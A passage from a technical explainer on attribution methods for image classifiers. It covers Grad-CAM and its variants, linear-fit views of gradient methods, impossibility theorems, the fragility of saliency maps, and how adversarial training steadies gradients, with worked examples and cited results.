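2. Average the derivatives over the Z = 196 positions of each map k to get its weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij, where A^k_ij is the activation in row i and column j.
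3. Add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU: L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k_ij).
4. Enlarge the 14 by 14 result to the size of the image and rescale it to between 0 and 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe each weight as a "partial linearization" of the network above the chosen layer. A full linearization at that layer has 100,352 coefficients, which Grad-CAM replaces with 512 weights. Multiplying a weight by Z gives the rate at which the score changes when its feature map rises by the same small amount at every position. Multiplying the weights by the activations gives an estimated contribution relative to zero, as in gradient times input.

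The ReLU removes positions that count against the class. The final rescaling removes the overall size of the values, so a clear heatmap does not mean that the network gives the class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰, but the heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog.

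### When the weights are true coefficients

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM requires a network that averages each feature map to a single number and then applies one linear layer:

F_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

S_c = Σ_k w_k·F_k

The first step is global average pooling. Zhou and colleagues set the intercept of the linear layer to zero, which had little effect on accuracy. CAM then uses the weights of the linear layer to combine the feature maps:

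M_ij = Σ_k w_k·A^k_ij

To compare this with Grad-CAM, substitute the first formula into the second and differentiate. Raising one activation by a small amount raises its map's average by 1/Z of that amount, so

∂S_c/∂A^k_ij = w_k/Z

at every position. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, and α_k = w_k/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore M_ij/Z, and rescaling removes the constant. The values M_ij/Z also add up exactly to the class score.

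In these networks, the coefficient assumption is true of the last step, where the score is a linear regression on the averages F_k, with the same coefficients for every image and for changes of any size. But the network computes those features from the pixels nonlinearly. A CAM map shows where on the final grid the score comes from, but not why the filters responded there.

ResNets and several other common networks already end in pooling and one linear layer. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace them and retrain the network, which made it slightly less accurate. Grad-CAM works on the original network, but the weights it computes there are not the coefficients of a linear layer.

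### What the average loses

A fully connected layer can give the same pattern a positive weight in one part of the image and a negative weight in another. Averaging the gradient hides such differences. Suppose a layer has two feature maps with four positions each:

| Position | Map 1: activation | Map 1: gradient | Map 2: activation | Map 2: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
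| Top right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The average gradient is 0.5 for map 1 and 0 for map 2, so Grad-CAM assigns 0.5 to the top left and 0 to the bottom right. But the activation of 2 at the bottom right has a gradient of 1, and their product is 2. If the rest of the network is linear with no intercept, the score is 2.5, and Grad-CAM misses four fifths of it. Map 2's weight of zero is a correct sensitivity, because raising the map equally at all four positions would leave the score unchanged, but it does not measure the effect of an activation at one position.

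The opposite error can also occur. If the gradients of map 2 were 1, 1, 1 and 0, its weight would be 0.75, and Grad-CAM would give 1.5 to the bottom right, where the activation has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that Grad-CAM can highlight places the model did not use for this reason. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

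H_ij = Σ_k A^k_ij · ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

In the example, HiResCAM gives 0.5 to the top left and 2 to the bottom right. Draelos and Carin prove that if one fully connected layer follows the feature maps, these products are exactly the terms the layer sums to get the score, apart from the intercept. They explicitly link this to regression, since each product is a coefficient of the final layer times the value of its feature. With several fully connected layers, this is not guaranteed. HiResCAM is then gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels, and can fail in the same ways.

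Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the objection on a modified VGG-16 whose score cannot depend on the bottom 24% of each image. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower nine of the fourteen rows of the last feature maps to the classifier. Units in the remaining rows respond to much of the image, but not to the bottom 24%. The network's top five predictions still included the correct class for 87.0% of ImageNet images.

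The researchers then made two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. They divided the size of the heatmap in the blind part by the size of the whole heatmap, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct result is zero, but Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. A perfectly even map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part.

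HiResCAM scored zero on both sets because the gradient is zero wherever the researchers removed the connections. But it also left the bottom 61% of each image blank, although only 24% had no effect on the network's output. A unit in a late layer responds to a large patch of the image, but enlarging the grid assigns the unit's score only to the area around its position. So even exact coefficients for feature maps don't give an exact map of the pixels.

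### Other ways to weight the maps

Several variants keep one weight per feature map but calculate it differently. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) uses a weighted average of the positive gradients, with the aim of locating several instances of an object. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, calculated the weights in this average for 10,000 images and found that nearly all were close to one half. The method is therefore practically Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients in proportion to the activations. In the two-map example, leaving out constant factors, the results are:

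| Method | Weight of map 2 | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Positive gradients only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | Different at each position | 0.5 | 2 |

XGrad-CAM gives each feature map the same total as HiResCAM but spreads it across positions in proportion to the activations. If a map has an activation of 1 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and 0, XGrad-CAM gives 0.5 to each position, while HiResCAM gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. In the test with the blind network, XGrad-CAM did no better than Grad-CAM.

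Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM do not use gradients. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero and weights the map by the relative drop in the score, which is closer to the map's contribution than a gradient is. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and reruns the network. Both methods need one run per map, and both still scored between 18% and 21% in the blind part. Using one weight for a whole map is enough to cause the error, even when that weight is not a gradient.

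In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) seek a compromise between one weight per map and a separate gradient at every position. They arrange the gradients in a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each feature map, and use singular value decomposition to keep only its strongest patterns. They prove that the strongest pattern alone approximates the gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM does. In the two-map example, this pattern contains all of map 2's gradients and none of map 1's. The result is 0 at the top left, which misses the smaller contribution, and 2 at the bottom right, which captures the larger one that Grad-CAM misses.

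On photographs, the method from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues placed more of the heatmap on the object than HiResCAM or Grad-CAM did. Before they combined layers, the object received 1.72 times the share it would get in an even map, compared with 1.63 for HiResCAM and 1.53 for Grad-CAM. However, HiResCAM keeps all of the gradient, while even five patterns contain only 63% to 69% of its squared size. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that they give up accuracy about small changes to get a more concentrated map.

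### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested Grad-CAM by drawing boxes around objects in the ILSVRC-15 validation images. They kept the positions with at least 15% of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The errors, in per cent, were:

| Method | Localisation, one guess | Localisation, five guesses | Classification, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
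| Plain gradient | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, retrained network | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |

A box counts as correct only if the network predicts the right class. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.69 points over CAM may therefore come from using a better classifier. When the network was allowed five guesses, CAM did better. Grad-CAM's lead over plain gradients is more convincing because both methods used the same network.

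This test, like the earlier contest entry by Simonyan and colleagues, provides little evidence about whether the weights are good coefficients. In a simplified version of the test, the error fell from 59.65% to 58.19% when Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the derivatives with their absolute values, even though coefficients without signs cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. They point out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises the loss of signs.

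Draelos and Carin argue that explanations should not be judged by object outlines. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map should highlight the tracks. In their comparison on a network where HiResCAM is exact, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped better with object outlines than HiResCAM's did, by 31.8% to 29.1%. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to 42 online workers, with five judging each pair. The workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. The averaging evidently spreads the highlights over more of the object, which makes the map look better without making it more faithful.

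Another of the original tests is closer to measuring contributions. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and recorded how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's agreement was the highest of the three, but still weak.

### Guided Grad-CAM and the human studies

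A Grad-CAM heatmap can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but it is too coarse to show the stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail within the highlighted region by enlarging the heatmap and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the result of guided backpropagation. The product is neither a sensitivity nor a contribution, since guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass.

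Selvaraju and colleagues tested these combined maps in two studies with online workers. In the first, 43 workers saw maps for photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and chose which one each map depicted. The study used 90 image-category pairs and four kinds of map, and collected nine ratings for each map. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Multiplying deconvnet maps by Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%. Guessing would give 50%, and workers still often chose the wrong object with the combined maps.

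In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. Workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Workers could tell which network was better from either kind of map, and adding Grad-CAM helped modestly. A map can help people identify the better network without accurately explaining any one prediction, because the better network may simply produce more convincing maps.

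Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 82%. Grad-CAM's coarse maps were enough to show that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy rose to 90%.

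### Choosing a layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers, whose units respond to smaller and simpler patterns. More nonlinear layers also lie between an early layer and the score, so the gradient there describes the score's response to a smaller range of changes in the activations. At the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling, the coefficients are exact, but the feature map's spatial grid is coarse.

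The coarse grid limits how much detail any weighting can show. On a 14 by 14 grid, each position covers 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this is why a segmentation system guided by Grad-CAM missed thin bicycles. Zhou and colleagues removed the last few layers of GoogLeNet to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7. The modified network classified images less accurately but located objects better.

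Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object must cover about four grid positions for the heatmap's peak to land on it reliably. That is about 2% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid and 8% on a 7 by 7 grid. In their experiments, adding a map from a finer layer helped when the object covered fewer than about four positions. Combining layers raised the share of peaks that landed on the object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

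### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

A vision transformer uses tokens instead of convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. Attention layers then mix information between the tokens. A standard model has an extra class token and computes the class scores from that token alone.

The usual adaptation arranges the patch tokens back into a grid and makes one feature map from each position in their lists of numbers. ViT-B/16, a common model, has 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, which gives 768 maps of 14 by 14. The rest of the calculation stays the same. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) takes the activations from the end of the last block, while *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes taking them from a normalisation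 layer in that block as common practice.

The exact position matters because patch tokens affect the class token only through attention. After the last attention step, changing a patch token doesn't change a standard model's score, so its gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank. An activation from the end of the last block is useful only if the classifier also uses the patch tokens, for example by averaging them. Applying weights from the class token's gradients to the patch tokens can avoid a blank map. But this multiplies one token's coefficients by other tokens' activations, and at the last layer those activations don't affect the score.

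*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified how they adapted the method or cited work that did. Depending on the choice of layer, position within the layer and gradient, a standard ViT-B/16 can produce well over 100 different heatmaps for the same prediction. For one photograph of a terrier, some maps marked the dog, some marked the background, and some looked almost inverted. If a paper reports only that it used Grad-CAM, readers therefore can't tell which coefficients it calculated.

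Grad-CAM's poor results on transformers may reflect the choice of layer as much as the method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of a small transformer and removed pixels in order of importance. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, where lower is better, compared with 0.480 for a random order and 0.221 for attention rollout, which traces attention through all the layers. However, Grad-CAM also scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on convolutional networks in the same study, so the transformer architecture cannot fully explain the poor results.

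Other adaptations differentiate the score with respect to the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from the others. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, 2025) justifies this with a first-order Taylor expansion, the same argument that Simonyan and colleagues used for pixels. Unlike pixel values, a token's attention weights over all the tokens must add up to 1. The derivative for one weight describes a change in that weight alone, but in the running network at least one other weight has to change as well.

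## How far from the input does a linear description hold?

Attribution methods can give different numbers for the same prediction, partly because they describe the network over different sets of inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight common methods each fit a linear model to the network, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error of the fit.

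### Eight methods as linear fits

Han and colleagues call their framework local function approximation. Given a network f and an input x0, an explanation is the linear model g that minimises the average loss

E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, and a method can either add ξ to the input or multiply the input by it. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f at the changed input.

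An ordinary regression compares outputs. The four gradient methods in the framework compare slopes instead, using what Han and colleagues call the gradient-matching loss:

ℓ = ‖∇f − ∇g‖²

Both gradients are taken with respect to ξ. A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so the best fit is the w that minimises the sum of squared distances to the network's gradients in the neighbourhood, which is their average. If the changes are Gaussian noise, this average is exactly what SmoothGrad computes from the same noisy copies. C-LIME, which fits the outputs, only approaches it as the number of copies grows.

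The other methods in the framework switch features off. KernelSHAP works like LIME, but weights the altered inputs so that the coefficients equal Shapley values. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the output falls.

The table gives the neighbourhood for each method and the method's result in the running example, F(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2, at the input (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros.

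| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | Fitted to | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added, shrinking to nothing | Slopes | 0 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added (σ = 1) | Slopes | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added (σ = 1) | Outputs | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 1 | 0.5 |
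| LIME | Random features set to zero | Outputs | 1 | 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero | Outputs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Change in output | 1 | 0.5 |

All the methods give the same result for x2 because F is linear in x2. For x1, the result depends on how much of the neighbourhood lies below the bend at x1 = 1. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion give the same result here only because the two features do not interact.

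The framework also covers path-sampled integrated gradients, which corresponds to fitting a linear model to scaled copies of the input, with copies closer to the original more likely. If the baselines are evenly spread, the attributions are half the coefficients of this linear fit.

Matching slopes does not determine the intercept. Han and colleagues suggest using f(0), the output for an input of zeros. This works if the network is linear, but in the running example the tangent at (2, 1) has an intercept of 1, while F(0, 0) is 0.

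### Where integrated gradients fits

Integrated gradients takes some care to fit into the framework. In their summary table, Han and colleagues multiply the whole input by one random number between 0 and 1. If only that number varies, the output changes at a single rate. Matching this rate determines the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features, because the features all change together.

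The proof in the paper's appendix separates the features by giving each one its own multiplier and differentiating with respect to each multiplier. But if the multipliers vary independently, the inputs fill a box between the baseline and the input, and the fit no longer gives integrated gradients. Take min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Averaging the derivatives over the box gives 5/6 to x1 and 1/2 to x2, which add up to 4/3, although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

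Recovering integrated gradients requires differentiating with respect to each multiplier separately and then evaluating the derivatives at points where all the multipliers are equal. These points lie on the straight line from the baseline to the input.

### Methods outside the framework

Any method that fits a model to f can depend only on the function f, not on how a network computes it. DeepLIFT is not such a method, because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Neither is guided backpropagation, because its attribution for 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) changes when the same function is written in another form.

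Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM for a different reason, placing it among methods whose attributions can be independent of the model. That claim seems too strong for networks that end in global average pooling, where Grad-CAM's weights are the last layer's coefficients up to a constant factor. A simpler reason to exclude it is that Grad-CAM describes the score as a function of internal feature maps, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function of the pixels.

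A method that takes absolute values also falls outside the framework, because a model with only positive weights cannot match even a linear network that has a negative coefficient.

### No free lunch

If a network is not linear, every linear description of it fails somewhere. Han and colleagues state this as a "no free lunch" theorem. They first define the distance between the network and the class of linear models:

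d = min over g of (max over x of the loss between f and g at x)

The quantity d is the largest loss of the best possible linear model. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood of x0, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of x0 is at least d.

The proof uses the straight line from x0 to the input where the explanation's loss is largest as the second neighbourhood. The explanation's largest loss on this line is therefore its largest loss anywhere. That loss is at least d, because every linear model has a loss of at least d at some input.

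In the running example, suppose x1 can range from 0 to 2 and the loss is the absolute error. The best linear model replaces the x1 term with 0.25 + 0.5·x1, which is off by 0.25 at x1 = 0, 1 and 2, so d = 0.25. The tangent at (2, 1) has no error when x1 is above 1, but it is off by 1 at x1 = 0.

The theorem does not give the distance from the input to the failure. The description may fail only once the second neighbourhood is large enough to include an input that no one cares about, and it could then still be useful. If the network is linear, d is 0 and one description can be right everywhere.

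### Why methods disagree

Han and colleagues conclude that methods disagree because they fit the network over different neighbourhoods with different losses. They tested this on two data sets, one of health and economic statistics for predicting life expectancy and one of home-equity loan applications. For 100 test cases, they either set the features that each method ranked lowest to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. If a method ranks features well, these changes should barely affect the output.

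Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best when features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. A ranking of methods from one test may therefore not carry over to a test that changes the input differently.

But different neighbourhoods cannot explain all of the disagreement. A linear regression has the same slopes everywhere, so the neighbourhood makes no difference, but the methods still disagreed when Han and colleagues applied them to one. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad returned the coefficients, which measure sensitivity, while the methods that scale features or switch them off returned the coefficients times the feature values, which measure contribution.

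The same difference probably explains much of the disagreement on their neural network for life expectancy. Like the plain gradient, gradient times input uses only the gradient at the input, but its attributions resembled those of integrated gradients and occlusion. The network's mean squared error was only slightly lower than a linear regression's (8.23 × 10⁻⁵ against 9.80 × 10⁻⁵), so the network may have been close to linear.

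Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the coefficients of a linear model. For continuous features, they prefer the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or integrated gradients without the final multiplication. This is good advice for measuring sensitivities, but finding how much each investment contributed to the final capital, as in the example from Ancona and colleagues, requires the multiplication.

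The same method can also produce different attributions for networks trained from different random seeds. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, the average correlation between the attributions of such networks was only 0.52.

### What complete methods cannot reveal nearby

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a description accurate near the input can fail far away. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, conversely, methods that account for the whole change from a baseline can fail to reveal how the network behaves near the input. The theorems cover every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP.

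Two functions of one feature show why:

A(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

B(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2. With only one feature, completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But at the input, A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of −1, because B rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls. A user therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether raising the feature a little would raise or lower the output.

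Suppose the user answers "raise" with probability p whenever the attribution is 1. The answer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, the same as if the user guessed without seeing the attribution. Functions of many features have the same problem, because adding either A or B to any network increases this feature's integrated-gradients or SHAP attribution by 1.

The theorems require a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily meet this condition. This worst-case result shows that attributions alone cannot guarantee the right answer, but a particular trained network may be smooth enough for its attributions to be informative. The theorems don't apply to the plain gradient because it is not complete. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the right answer by definition.

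Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state precisely what they want to know and then test it by running the network. To check whether raising x1 from 2 to 2.5 changes F, a user can evaluate F at a few values in that range. This takes several runs for each question, whereas one attribution covers all the features at once, but the runs measure the change in F directly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if they contain even one group of features that interact. For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. No pair of scores, one per feature, can be added to predict all three results. The paper proposes assigning attributions to groups of features instead.

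### When the methods have to agree

If a network is nearly linear, its slopes hardly change, and the choice of neighbourhood matters little. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, turn this into a theorem. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that give zero to any feature the function does not depend on. For a smooth function, every such method gives

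attribution = gradient at the input × (x − x′) + remainder

The remainder is the attribution the method gives to the curved part of the function. If all features lie between 0 and 1, its size is at most

L·N·M/2

where N is the number of features and M is the greatest curvature anywhere in that range, measured by the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). L measures how strongly the method reacts to small changes in the function's outputs. For a linear function, M is 0 and all these methods reduce to gradient times the change in the feature.

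The bound is loose for images. With 150,528 features, N/2 is about 75,000, so M would have to be tiny for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound also depends on the curvature over the whole range of inputs, including inputs unlike any image.

The theorem assumes that L is finite, which is not true of integrated gradients. The function ε·sin(k(x1 − x2)) never exceeds ε, but with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns εk to x1 and −εk to x2. These values grow in magnitude without limit as k increases. The general conclusion still holds for integrated gradients, because an average of the gradients on the line cannot be further from the gradient at the input than the farthest gradient on the line is.

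Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by approximating them with smooth functions. However, the closer the approximation, the more sharply it turns at each bend, so M grows without limit. In the running example, gradient times input gives x1 an attribution of 0 and integrated gradients gives it 1, although F is linear on both sides of the bend.

One proposal treats the usual axioms as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, assigns each feature an attribution for each such function, and builds other functions by adding these together. With two features and one natural choice of attributions for the box functions, the attribution of x1 is the network's average output when x1 stays fixed and x2 varies over its whole range.

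The resulting description covers distant inputs, but its values are no longer coefficients. In the running example, with x1 ranging from 0 to 2 and x2 from 0 to 1, both features get 1.25. They add up to 2.5 instead of 1.5, and a feature with no effect would get the network's average output instead of zero.

### How quickly the coefficients change

Experiments show that the coefficients can change a great deal between images that look the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) used 512 ImageNet images that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. It compared the maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT before and after small changes to the pixels.

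The simplest test was to raise or lower each pixel value by 8 at random. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 2% of their pixels, so the maps kept some information, but most of the pixels a user would look at had changed.

Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. An algorithm took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that altered the map most, and kept only results with the same predicted class. In one example, the highlights moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, which fits with its averaging of gradients over a long line.

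Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with second derivatives. If δ is a small change to the input and H is the Hessian of the class score S, then

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H·δ

For a linear model, the Hessian H is zero and the gradient map never changes. The map can change if the score has the form q(w·x), where q is a nonlinear function. If an input change δ has size ε at every pixel and the same sign as that pixel's weight, w·x changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,528 equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, this sum is about 388, so w·x changes by about 388 times as much as each pixel does.

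This model explains why the number of pixels matters, but not why their ranking changes, because its gradient is always a multiple of w and so the pixels' relative importance is fixed. A change in ranking requires several units that respond to different combinations of pixels, as in a deeper network.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They searched for a slightly altered image that minimised

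‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ·‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖²

where h is the attribution map, x_adv is the altered image, and γ sets how strongly the search keeps the network's output fixed. A ReLU network has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, which gives the search nothing to follow. During the search, they therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz))

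A larger β gives a sharper bend. After the search, they tested the altered images on the original ReLU network.

They did this for six methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, using 100 images per method on VGG-16. The maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. They could make the map for a picture of a dog look like the map for a cat, or make it contain a written message.

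The altered images lie on a surface where the network's output is constant, and the gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. If the gradient turns sharply over a short distance, the surface must be strongly curved. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a softplus network, the change in the direction of the gradient between two points on the surface is at most

β·C·(distance between the points along the surface)

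where C depends on the network's weights. The bound becomes useless as β grows and softplus approaches ReLU.

A smaller β makes the maps more stable. In the running example, replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 1 changes the derivative for x1 at (2, 1) from 0 to 0.269. SmoothGrad has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU unit, the softplus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over noise from a bell-shaped distribution close to the normal one. Softplus needs only one backward pass. In deeper networks the equivalence does not hold exactly, but the maps look similar.

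Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each plain gradient map still correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own input. But the coefficients are accurate over such a short distance that they do not apply to another image that looks identical.

### Training networks to have steadier gradients

One can also change the network so that its gradients vary less. Adversarial training was designed to protect networks against small, deliberate changes to the input that cause misclassification. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the change within a fixed limit that increases the error most, and the network learns from the altered image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that gradients looked like noise in ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features in adversarially trained ones, without averaging.

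Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how the error changes around an image. They compared gradients a small but finite distance apart, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's class scores are zero within each linear region and so miss changes in the gradient between regions. After some further training of a ResNet-18 on altered images, the curvature around 100 test images fell sharply.

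Their attacks on the network also indicate how far the linear description holds. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image, while a 20-step attack recalculates the gradient along the way. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the extra steps would gain little. With changes of up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, the accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was:

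| Network | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 56.9% |

The gradient at the image poorly predicts the effect of even changes this small in the ordinary network, but predicts it much better after adversarial training. These are gradients of the training error, which includes the softmax step, so the result does not transfer exactly to class scores.

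Steadier gradients come at a cost in accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of different sizes. The ordinary network classified 92.20% of unaltered images correctly, and the others did worse:

| Largest change (scale of 0 to 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

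How much accuracy adversarial training loses varies with the network. In 2018 experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, adversarial training against changes of up to 8 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.9% to 79.4%, and that of a wider network from 94.6% to 87.3%.

Tsipras and colleagues use a made-up classification problem to explain why a robust classifier can be less accurate than an ordinary one. One feature agrees with the correct class 95% of the time. Many others are only weakly related to the class, but their average predicts it almost perfectly. An ordinary classifier uses the average and is more than 99% accurate. An attacker can reverse all the weak features with small changes, so a robust classifier has to ignore them and rely on the first feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

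The same pattern appeared in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute coefficients from 41.08 to 13.69 and left weight only on pixels strongly related to the digit. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 92.10% to 70.05%. Both sets of coefficients described their own classifiers exactly, and the second set was sparser because adversarial training had produced a different classifier that relied on fewer pixels.

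The same may be true of deep networks. If an ordinary network relies on many weak patterns, its attribution map can be noisy and still accurate. A clean map from a robust network does not explain the ordinary network's predictions.

Robust gradients may look meaningful because of how the network behaves in directions that training data barely constrain. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, so the data provide little information about how the output should change in directions that lead away from them. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove that for very small noise, the share of the output's squared change that comes from noise leading away from realistic images equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points in those directions. If the network ignores such noise, its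 gradient must point along changes that occur in real images.

They also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier points only along features that help distinguish the classes, so it would be zero across an irrelevant background. Their experiments suggest that robust training moves networks towards this ideal, but too much robustness moves them past it and reduces accuracy.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that classifiers that average their predictions over noisy copies of the input have recognisable gradients, as adversarially trained classifiers do. But looking meaningful to a person does not show that a gradient gives the correct coefficients. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) points out that an image can be changed in countless ways to look more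 like a given class, and a gradient along any of them would look equally sensible.

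## Which problems of regression coefficients do gradients share?

Even a gradient that describes the network perfectly can mislead, because it shares the problems of coefficients in an ordinary linear regression. A coefficient's size depends on the units of its feature, the data may not determine how to divide credit among correlated features, and a feature with no relation to the outcome can have a large coefficient.

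### Units

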